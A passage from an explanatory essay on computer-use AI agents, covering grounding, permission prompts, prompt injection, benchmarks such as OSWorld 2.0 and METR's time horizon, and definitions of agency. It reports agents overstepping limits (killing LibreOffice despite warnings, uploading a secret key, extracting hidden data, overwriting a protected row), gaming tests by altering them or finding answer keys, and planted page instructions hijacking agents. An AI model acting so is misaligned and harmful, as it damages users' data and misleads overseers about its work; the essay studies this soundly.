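Resending the whole history takes more tokens when it consists of screenshots. Eight turns send 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 images. At 1,196 tokens each, that is about 43,000 tokens for one short form. Forty turns would send 820 images, or nearly a million tokens. Harnesses can reduce the total by removing old screenshots. SuperBrowser keeps only a caption of each earlier page, much as a person remembers roughly what was on a page after leaving it. But Anthropic advises developers using its newest models not to delete earlier screenshots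 themselves, because this invalidates the written reasoning that came after them. It offers a way to clear the screenshots on its own servers instead.

### How a model learns where to click

After a model decides to press "Submit claim", it still has to find the button. Matching an intended action to the right element or point on the screen is called grounding, and developers can train it separately from planning.

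A training example for grounding consists of a screenshot, an instruction and the correct location. The model receives the screenshot and an instruction such as "click the Submit claim button", and outputs coordinates as tokens. Training makes the correct coordinates more probable. Some systems give coordinates in pixels, while others, including SuperBrowser's vision model, divide every image into a grid from 0 to 1000 in both directions. On such a grid, the centre of the booking field would be (500, 417), whatever the size of the image.

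Reinforcement learning can then refine the result. In a simple version, the model proposes a point, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the point falls inside the button and 0 if it doesn't. This fits the task better than imitating a single answer, because a click anywhere on the button has the same effect. It also avoids most of the credit assignment problem that arises with whole trajectories, since each attempt is one action with its own score.

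Good training examples are easier to collect for the web than for the desktop. Software can read the position of every element on a web page from the browser, so it can label millions of screenshots automatically. Desktop programs often expose much less of this information, so people labelled the screenshots for GroundCUA, an open dataset released in November 2025. It contains about 56,000 screenshots from 87 desktop applications, with more than 3.56 million labelled elements, or some 64 per screenshot. The GroundCUA paper reports that grounding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on this dataset, achieved leading results for their size with less than a tenth of the training data of earlier work. Careful labels on dense professional software seem to help more than a larger number of easy ones.

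In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, even though Opus was the stronger reasoner. Anthropic suggests that in complicated workflows, one model might plan while another clicks. It also reports that the 4.6 models were no more accurate at computer use with the highest setting for written reasoning than with the one below it, and attributes this to the work being mostly perceptual. With the lowest setting, however, the models made fewer mistakes than with no reasoning, so they had less to retry and used fewer tokens.

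Anthropic tried cutting the screenshot into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over it, but neither reliably improved accuracy. Putting the written instruction before the screenshot did. Anthropic's explanation is that the model then has the target available while it processes the image. These are one company's tests of its own models, published without detailed figures, so the results may not apply to other models.

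### From toy web pages to the desktop

Researchers had the idea of a program that could use computers in a general way well before language models made it practical. In 2017 a group from Stanford and OpenAI, including Andrej Karpathy, introduced World of Bits, a platform on which programs had to complete web tasks with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Its best-known part, MiniWoB, had about a hundred tiny synthetic pages with tasks such as pressing a named button or choosing a date. The programs learned from demonstrations and rewards, and had no general knowledge of what a booking or a refund is.

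The first language models to browse the web did so without a screen. For WebGPT, in 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. It could not fill in forms, such as those on an airline's website. Mind2Web (2023) collected more than 2,000 tasks from 137 real websites, together with the clicks, typing and menu choices people had used to complete them. Models trained on it mostly used the page's code to choose which element to act on.

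Anthropic released a general screen-control tool in October 2024, with an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The model took screenshots, interpreted the buttons and menus, and chose what to do. According to The Indian Express, this version was reportedly prone to errors and used a lot of tokens. In January 2025, OpenAI released Computer-Using Agent, a model that worked from screenshots, and Operator, a product that used the model to control a browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI integrated Operator into ChatGPT later that year.

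Companies also tried building the agent into the browser itself. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas for Apple computers in October. Atlas had an "agent mode" that could book hotels or work through a shopping list for paying users. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August, and OpenAI did so. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Shut Down Atlas Browser On August 9* (2026), Atlas's functions moved to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop application, another in the cloud for the agent to use by itself, and a side panel for Google Chrome. The article attributes the change to a belief at OpenAI that people want AI in the browsers they already have. The closure is therefore better evidence of people's attachment to their browsers than of whether a model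 can operate one.

The underlying models have changed just as quickly. According to *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, a guide from Browserless, a company that rents out cloud browsers, OpenAI switched off its specialised `computer-use-preview` model on 23 July 2026. Developers now use the same actions with general-purpose models.

During 2026 the large companies extended control from the browser to the whole desktop. On 23 March Anthropic released a preview in which Claude operates a subscriber's own Mac, after buying Vercept, a start-up that made a computer-use agent. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in June that Google had added control of browsers, mobile apps and desktops to one of its cheaper models. On 1 October GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of computer control for its Copilot assistant on macOS and Windows.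 As of early October 2026, the stand-alone Atlas browser has gone, while screen control has become an ordinary feature of general assistants.

### Screen control, program interfaces and command lines

A program can often do through an interface designed for other programs what a person does through the screen. Such an interface is called an API (application programming interface). If the airline had one for refunds, the eight turns in the table might shrink to a single request:

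```
claim_refund(booking="K7QX2M", date="2026-09-14", pay_to="card")
```

The request needs no screenshot or coordinates, and it still works if the airline moves a button on its website. If the date is missing, the airline's server can return an error that identifies the missing field. A command line offers similar advantages for work on the computer itself. One typed command can rename 300 files, which would take hundreds of clicks with a mouse.

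An agent can use an API only if somebody has built one. An airline may provide one to large travel agents but not to passengers, and an old accounting program may have only its on-screen windows. GitHub presents desktop control as a way to reach such software, which has no API, command line or Model Context Protocol connection. Screen control works with the widest range of programs because every program that people use has to have a screen interface.

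Products therefore combine the methods. Claude's desktop agent first looks for a "connector" to a service such as Google Calendar or Slack, and uses the mouse and keyboard only if it can't find a suitable one. For reading a known web page, Anthropic recommends a tool that fetches the text without a browser. A refund agent built this way would search the mailbox through a connector, fill in the airline's form in the browser, and save the confirmation with a file command.

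A model can also control the mouse and keyboard by writing code. In an example OpenAI publishes for GPT-6 Astra, the model does this with short Python programs and inspects a screenshot after each small group of actions. If 40 refund claims need the same five keystrokes, a loop of a few lines can enter them all. But the loop would also repeat any mistake about the form 40 times, so checking a screenshot between groups matters more than it does with single clicks.

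The choice of interface also affects how much credit an agent deserves for getting the passenger's refund. If the internet is an assembly line, as Barandiaran and Almendros propose, a refund API is one of its most constrained stretches. The airline's programmers have already done much of the work for an agent that can use only the API. An agent that completes an unfamiliar form on screen has handled more of the variation itself. Whether operating a screen gives a system anything like a body is a separate question, and part of the philosophical argument about agency.

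### Permission prompts

An API can limit an agent to refund claims, but an agent that controls the mouse in a browser where the passenger has logged in can do whatever she could do there, including changing her password or buying another ticket. Developers try to limit this by having the agent ask for permission, though they differ on which actions require it.

Claude's desktop agent asks for permission before using each application that lacks a connector, but not before every action within it. GitHub's Copilot does the same and lets the user mark certain applications as always allowed. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for permission to use websites, though the user can choose to have them approved automatically and can take over the browser at any time. Permission for an application or a website can allow more than the task requires. If a passenger wants an airline refund, permission to use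 Chrome also covers the passenger's bank, and permission to use the airline's site also covers the page that sells upgrades.

Asking about consequences would be closer to what she cares about. Anthropic advises developers to have a person confirm financial transactions, acceptance of terms and other decisions with real effects. It also advises that the harness check each action in a batch separately, since a batch could fill in a form and submit it in one turn. But the harness can't always distinguish the clicks that have consequences, because it records the same "click at (960, 780)" whether the button submits a claim or closes an advert. The model or extra software has to identify the button first.

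A click that was correct when approved can be wrong by the time it happens, because the page may have changed. For example, a banner that loads in between could put a different button under the approved coordinates. OpenAI publishes an example harness that permits only a plain left click on one particular element of a page. To guard against such changes, it checks the position when the model proposes the click and again immediately before clicking.

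Every approval prompt also makes the agent less independent. If the passenger has to approve all eight turns, she might as well fill in the form herself, and after the first few she may stop reading what she approves. If she approves everything in advance, the agent can work independently, but she loses the protection that the prompts gave her. Most products require approval for some turns but not all.

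### When a web page gives instructions

The agent has to take guidance from the pages it visits. If the form requires dates with the day first, it should enter them that way. If a notice directs passengers with cancelled flights to another page, it should go there. But anyone who can put text on a page can also put instructions there, and some may conflict with what the passenger asked for. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants such instructions deliberately.

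The difficulty arises because the passenger's request, the harness's rules and the text of the web page all reach the language model in one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part came from, and training teaches the model to give the parts different authority, but nothing in the network makes it impossible for a sentence from the page to influence the next action as the passenger's request would. Screenshots have the same weakness, since a model that can read the label on a button can read any other words in the picture. A traditional form-filling program has less trouble because it treats the text on a page as data and does not take instructions from it.

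Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the user's. It trains its models to resist such instructions and has added classifiers, separate programs that scan what the browser returns for suspicious text. When a classifier finds some, it prompts the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic notes that this extra protection does not suit every case, such as a system with no person present, and tells developers to keep their other precautions in place. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being.

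A filter can't remove every instruction, because the agent needs some of them to complete the form. It has to separate instructions that help with the passenger's task from those that replace it, which requires some understanding of the task. "Choose a voucher for faster processing" might be honest advice from the airline or an attempt to save money, and the right response depends on whether the passenger would take a voucher.

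For this reason, much of the practical advice is about limiting the damage when the model makes a mistake. Anthropic recommends running the agent on an isolated virtual machine, restricting it to an approved list of sites, and keeping passwords and other sensitive data out of its reach. If a task requires logging in, the agent should have its own account with few privileges. If an agent can open only the airline's site, and its account can only claim refunds, it can still send a bad claim but cannot reach the passenger's bank.

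## How reliably do these systems complete long sequences of tasks?

An agent may need about a dozen steps to get a passenger's refund confirmed, starting from their mailbox, while an expense claim at work can take hundreds. Even if mistakes are rare at each step, a longer task gives the agent more chances to make one, and the task may fail unless the agent notices and fixes the mistake.

### How errors add up

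Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$, that one failed step ruins the task, and that the steps are independent, so success at one doesn't affect the chances at the next. The probability of completing all $n$ steps is then

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that succeeds at each step with probability $p = 0.98$ completes a 10-step task 82% of the time and a 50-step task only 36% of the time. If it catches and repairs 80% of its errors, the share of steps that leave an unrepaired error falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the agent completes about 82% of 50-step tasks.

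The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that copies the wrong booking reference will probably also fail every later step that uses it. Tasks also differ in difficulty. An agent that makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 96% of steps right on the other half still averages 98%. But it completes 56% of 50-step tasks, compared with 36% for an agent that gets 98% of steps right on every task, because all its errors fall in the same half.

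How likely an agent is to repair an error depends on the kind of error. A missing flight date triggers an error message, which the agent is unlikely to miss, but a wrong but plausible amount triggers none. An agent that repairs 80% of its errors might therefore repair every missing date and no wrong amounts. The formula explains why length matters so much, but it predicts a particular agent's score poorly.

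### Succeeding every time

A company that uses an agent to process refunds needs it to work every day, while a passenger needs it to work only once. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is $0.8^8$, or about 17%.

But an agent could also score 80% by always completing the same 80% of tasks and always failing the rest. It would complete those tasks eight times out of eight, and the company could learn which others to give to a person. The two agents would score about the same on a benchmark that runs each task once.

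Golubev and colleagues' coding agent solved 39.0% of problems in one attempt and 58.4% within ten. If every problem had been equally hard for the agent and its attempts independent, it would have solved more than 99% within ten. Its failures were therefore concentrated on problems that it almost never solved, even with repeated attempts.

### WebArena and OSWorld

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues introduced *WebArena*, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other kinds of website. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.4% of the tasks, while people completed 78.2%.

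OSWorld, which the research group XLANG Lab released in April 2024, extended this kind of test to the whole desktop, with 369 tasks in ordinary programs. People completed about 72.4% of them, while the best model in the original paper completed 12.2%. Top scores had reached about 30% by July 2025, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In March 2026, Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reported that GPT-5.4 had passed the human score with 75.0%, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%.

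These scores don't all come from the same version of the test. In July 2025 the developers released a corrected edition, described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). According to Digitalic, it fixed more than 300 problems with the instructions and scoring. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on web data that changes.

Most of the tasks are short. In one, the agent has to fill the background layer of an image with green and leave the object layer alone. The research institute Epoch AI found that only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps and 5% need more than 50. An agent can therefore beat the human score without having to keep track of work that lasts several hours.

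Scoring the intermediate stages makes even these tasks look harder. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 of them into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models, checked against human judgements, to decide which subgoals an agent had met. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The agents' mistakes included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

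### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests agents on 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for an original OSWorld task. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 for an original task.

In one workflow, similar to the refund claim, an employee wants the agent to submit a travel expense claim through an old company portal. The agent has to read the expenses policy, extract the right amount from messy receipts, match the receipts with emails and bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve, so the agent should ask her before submitting.

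To make such workflows repeatable, the researchers built 31 websites, including ones for email, banking and team chat. Software sends the mid-task messages, and a language model plays the user, answering questions using a fixed set of facts. Two people completed every task to check that it was possible.

Software checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per workflow. Binary scoring counts a workflow only if every checkpoint passes, while partial scoring gives credit for the checkpoints that pass. If 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints pass, the agent gets 96% in partial scoring and zero in binary. Partial credit makes sense for a slide deck that lacks one chart, but less so for an expense claim with the wrong amount.

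The best agent in the paper completed about a fifth of the workflows:

| Model and setting | Binary score | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per turn | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per turn | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per turn | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per turn | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
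| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per turn | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, one action per turn | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only about five points in partial score, but Opus completes 50% more workflows. It used far more computation to do so, writing about 224,000 tokens per task compared with about 37,000 for GPT-5.5. Dividing cost by success rate gives roughly $350 per completed workflow for Opus 4.8 and $200 for GPT-5.5, not including the cost of having a person check which workflows are complete.

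An agent could be equally good at each step of the old and new benchmarks and still score very differently, because the new benchmark's workflows are much longer. If Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of those workflows, and each took 318 independent, equally difficult steps, its success rate per step was about 99.4%. At that rate it would complete 83% of 30-step tasks, and Yuan and colleagues put the leading agents at 79 to 83% on the original OSWorld. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 77%, compared with its actual 83.5%. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the close match for Opus 4.7 is partly luck.

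Within OSWorld 2.0, scores also fall as workflows get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared by workflow length completed more than 10% of those that take a person 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer.

Length doesn't fully explain how difficult a workflow is for agents, though. Of the workflows that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, and 44% were hard, with average partial scores below 0.3.

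### What goes wrong in a long task

Yuan and colleagues conclude that most of the agents' failures don't come from an inability to click or write code. In one workflow, an agent has to process purchase orders while coworkers send messages in a team chat. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed one approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Both did much of the work correctly but failed to keep track of what the task now required.

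Agents also lost track of information they had found. For instance, the agent lost precise details of the expense claim when it moved between programs, because it had kept them only in its compressed reasoning. In another workflow, weaker agents submitted an application without the required financial evidence, although they could have asked the user for it.

Other failures come from the delay between taking a screenshot and acting on it. On a travel site, an agent fails to close a moving advert that a person could close easily. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot, but the advert has moved by the time the harness clicks.

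Recovery and repair together accounted for less than 7% of every model's activity. This figure doesn't measure the share of errors the agents caught, since an agent that made few errors would also have little to repair. But these agents made many errors, and sometimes noticed a problem without changing their plan. They seem to have repaired far fewer than 80% of their errors.

When agents couldn't do a task the normal way, they often forced a workaround. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, they bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. One agent repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Another uploaded a project along with a secret access key. The benchmark checks for such side effects separately, so a workflow can count as complete even if the agent left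 the user worse off.

### Scores since the paper

Clark predicted in July that scores on OSWorld 2.0 would climb as they had on the original, and they have. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project, with a binary score of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second with a binary score of 39.25%. The best binary score had more than doubled in about five months.

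The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A second entry for Opus 5, with the same effort and tool settings, has a binary score of 31.43%, so something other than those settings accounts for the gap of about 13 points. The 44.33% score also doesn't correspond to a whole number of workflows out of 108. It does match 43 out of 97, so the run may have left some out. The paper's 20.6% doesn't fit a total of 108 either, but it matches 22 out of 107. Steel.dev, a company that maintains its own table of results, lists Muse Spark 1.3 as the leader with only 32.0%. It warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in both tasks and grading.

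OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for the model of that name, but this is a partial score on a subset of the August release that works without internet access, so it isn't directly comparable with the 44% figure. Astra leads by a few points on that subset, where OpenAI gives Opus 5 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. On Snorkel's leaderboard, models with partial scores between 68% and 74% have binary scores between 31% and 40%. Astra might complete a similar share of workflows, though the subset could be easier or harder. Its improvement in speed is clearer. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

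### When the benchmark is wrong

A benchmark can record a failure even when the agent did the task correctly. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models from different companies reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

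The reviewers judged 15.3% of the failure verdicts wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had completed the task but the scoring program rejected its solution. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. The rate of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena, a test of office software, to five of 23 on WebArena, but these samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. On the 104 shared runs, individual reviewers' estimates of the rate ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

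Such mistakes matter more when scores are low. On the original OSWorld, the reviewers found that the scoring program had wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs, or 14%. Correcting mistakes at that rate would add about two points to a score of 83%, because only 17% of the runs were recorded as failures. It would add about 11 points to a score of 20.6%, raising it to 32%. The audit didn't include OSWorld 2.0, whose developers had already looked for this kind of mistake, so the true correction there is probably smaller. Even with the correction, most of the paper's workflows would remain incomplete.

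The audit can't show whether benchmarks underrate agents overall, because Dong and colleagues examined only failed runs. A scoring program that checks too little would also pass some runs that should have failed. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the program checks only the stops, a driving route with the right stops will pass.

The genuine failures resemble those in OSWorld 2.0. Mistakes in planning accounted for 35.2% and mistakes in checking results for 39.3%, while badly executed actions, such as clicks on the wrong control, accounted for only 13.9%. The most common single failure was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A harness could detect much of this repetition without a language model by comparing each screenshot with the previous one.

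### Checking the work after every round

If agents fail because they lose track of the task and skip their checks, a better harness should help even with the same model. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, tested this by dividing the work among three roles, usually with the same model in each:

- The manager keeps a written record of what the task requires, what the system has produced and what it has verified. It can't see or operate the computer. In each round it chooses one subtask and states what would count as completing it.
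- The executor carries out the subtask. It gets the record but not the history of earlier rounds, so its context doesn't keep growing.
- The auditor inspects the result with tools that can't change anything, and only its findings can mark a requirement as complete.

If the executor reported submitting the refund claim form but the auditor found no confirmation number, the claim would remain open and the manager would plan another attempt.

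Every comparison favoured the new harness:

| Benchmark | Model | Original setup | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

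WeaveBench gives the strongest evidence because it compares Claude Code alone with Claude Code in the new harness, using the same model. In one task, Claude Code alone kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the manager's record listed the evidence still missing, and later executors collected it.

The OSWorld 2.0 results are weaker evidence. The original setup took one screen action at a time, while the new harness could also use the command line, so some of the gain may come from having more tools. The numbers are also small. Qwen went from three completed workflows to nine, and Opus from seven to twelve. (The paper's abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3% for Opus, which would fit 35 tasks rather than 34.)

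Checking takes computation, but it can also reduce the total used. On 17 WeaveBench game tasks, Qwen's token use more than tripled, from 10.7 million per task to 34.3 million. Opus's fell from 16.5 million to 11.1 million, while its average score rose from 0.680 to 0.809. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of correction. The Opus result complicates Barandiaran and Almendros's point that agents achieve some efficiency only through exponential amounts of computation. Some of that computation evidently goes on repeating failed actions, which a better-organised system can avoid.

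### Is computer use solved?

Leon Furze, who writes about AI and education, claimed in September 2026 that computer use is solved. The claim is reasonable for the original OSWorld, where agents score higher than the people tested, and correcting the scoring mistakes would probably raise the agents' scores a little more. An agent that can find its way around an unfamiliar program and complete a two-minute task more than 80% of the time has largely solved the problem that researchers set in 2024.

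The evidence suggests that agents are still unreliable on longer tasks. Even the best entry on Snorkel's leaderboard completes fewer than half of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows. Ellis's *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents also performed well below people on a benchmark of long workflows across desktop, phone and web, published on 27 November 2026. In late 2026, a passenger who wants a refund can expect an agent to succeed most of the time, but an employee with a complicated expense claim cannot. Scores are rising quickly enough that this could change within a year.

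### METR's time horizon

A percentage depends on how hard a benchmark's tasks happen to be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to express ability in a more general unit, the length of task that a model can complete. It first records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then runs the model on tasks of many lengths, and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

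Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $\beta$ measures how sharply the model's success rate falls with each doubling of $t$, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the model's success rate is 50%.

A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the curve predicts a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can be trusted with any 12-hour job. If $\beta$ were 0.7, the same model would reach 80% only on tasks that take a person about three hours or less.

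*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half: 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came out at about 12 hours, roughly the latest value the test can support. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours, and it calls measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. METR can't locate the point where a model's success rate falls to half unless the tasks are long enough for the model to fail often.

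METR's time horizon estimate also depends on how it scores cheating. An agent may pass a ten-hour task by altering the tests or finding the answer key. Counting that run as a success raises the estimate, counting it as a failure lowers it, and discarding it leaves less data. Few of the test tasks are this long, so a handful of such runs could move the estimate by hours. METR said the figures it published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were not robust.

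Even METR's usable values don't carry over well to computer use. They come mostly from software tasks, where success falls fairly regularly as tasks get longer. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of the workflows in even the shortest group, so they didn't reach a 50% success rate at any task length in that comparison. Yuan and colleagues conclude that METR's trends transfer only partly to computer use, because moving screens, images and hidden information make some short tasks difficult for agents.

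### Success with human help

A long task can also succeed because a person stepped in. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents carried out inside OpenAI needed human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70 out of 100 tasks of this length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35 without help.

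A person might intervene to approve a purchase, supply information that only she has, or notice and correct the agent's misunderstanding of the task. In the first two cases, the work can still be called automatic, at least in the everyday sense. A human assistant who asks whether a taxi fare was for business is doing the job properly, and OSWorld 2.0 gives agents credit for asking such questions. But when a person has to find and correct a mistake, the agent has not completed the task automatically, even though the task may be recorded as a success.

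The agents in the OSWorld 2.0 study often submitted incomplete work without asking for help. In this they were more like a production line that keeps turning out faulty parts until someone happens to look, which needs constant supervision. A line that stops and sounds an alarm when it jams still runs automatically for most of the day, and one worker can look after several. Newer models may be better at asking for help. OpenAI says that Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for a reply before consequential decisions.

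On short tasks in structured software, current systems largely meet the weaker of Barandiaran and Almendros's two standards for an autonomous agent. On tasks that take a person several hours, they perform most of the steps automatically, but success still often depends on a person checking their work.

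## Is completing a sequence of tasks enough to be an autonomous agent?

OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", according to *Defining AI Agents*. This is close to Barandiaran and Almendros's weaker standard, an automatic system that is efficient on a sequence of multiple tasks. Both suggest that a system is an autonomous agent if it completes sequences of tasks efficiently and without human help.

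Completing a sequence of tasks might be sufficient for being an agent, or it might also be necessary. If it is necessary, a system that keeps failing at its tasks is not an agent, which is the conclusion people are tempted to draw from a low benchmark score. The claim that it is necessary needs separate testing, because it could exclude some agents even if every system that completes its tasks is an agent.

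### Definitions from software research

In the mid-1990s, researchers used "agent" for programs that filtered email or gathered information, and tried to say how these differed from other software. The broadest definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is anything that can be regarded as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) object that every program fits this definition if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output. A pocket calculator would count as an agent because it senses its keys and acts on its display. The refund system fits too, and would still fit if every claim it sent were wrong. Russell and Norvig meant the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

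Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab used a stricter definition, in which autonomous agents "inhabit some complex dynamic environment", sense and act in it autonomously, and so "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". Completing tasks comes closer to satisfying this definition than any of the other older ones. But the definition doesn't explain "autonomously", and Franklin and Graesser weren't sure that it excluded a payroll program.

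In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one. Under the weak notion, an agent operates autonomously, interacts with people or other agents, responds to changes around it and takes initiative. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, observe that today's AI agents sometimes realise these older ideas. The strong notion adds mental concepts such as belief and intention, which designers use to describe or build the system. Completing a sequence of tasks doesn't establish either kind of agency, because a system can finish many tasks without taking initiative, and its success rate doesn't show whether "intention" is the right word for what produced the result.

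Wooldridge and Jennings described autonomy as acting without direct intervention from people or other agents, and controlling one's own actions and internal state. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, replies that people don't fully control their actions and internal states either, yet nobody seriously doubts that they have some autonomy.

### What "own" adds

Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions of an agent and then wrote their own, which researchers still quote. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A spelling checker that corrects words as someone types might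 qualify. A thermostat does qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accept as an extreme case.

A thermostat qualifies because the definition lets the agenda come from anywhere, including evolved drives in animals and goals that someone else designed into software. An agenda is a system's "own" if it operates within the system, whoever chose it. Once someone has set the dial to 20 degrees, the thermostat compares the room with the setting and switches the heating without further instruction. A remote-controlled car has no agenda of its own in this sense, because the person holding the controller decides every turn.

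Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, whose work Sanchis summarises, set a stricter standard, under which an autonomous agent generates goals from its own motivations. The thermostat does not meet this standard, and neither does the refund system, because its goal came from the passenger.

The refund system has an agenda of its own in Franklin and Graesser's sense, because the harness keeps the request in the history and the model's output depends on that request at every step. A successful claim is reasonable evidence of such an agenda, since few systems would fill in the right form by accident. But it is no evidence that the system generated the goal, because the same clicks would get the refund whoever had the idea of claiming it.

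### Degrees of agency

Franklin and Graesser expected their definition to fail in borderline cases, and many researchers now treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so the same degree of control means greater efficacy on a real street than in a simulation. Goal complexity depends on factors such as how many subgoals a system must balance and order. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

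| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude the same autonomy rating, although AlphaGo only plays Go and Claude can operate a browser. They rate goal complexity separately and suggest task length as a rough measure of it, so an agent that learns to complete longer tasks mainly rises on that scale. The ability to generate its own goals appears at level 5 of goal complexity. Level 5 of autonomy requires only that a system perform all tasks without oversight, so a system could reach it while pursuing only goals that people gave it.

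Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
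| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only for approvals, failures and high-risk situations |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

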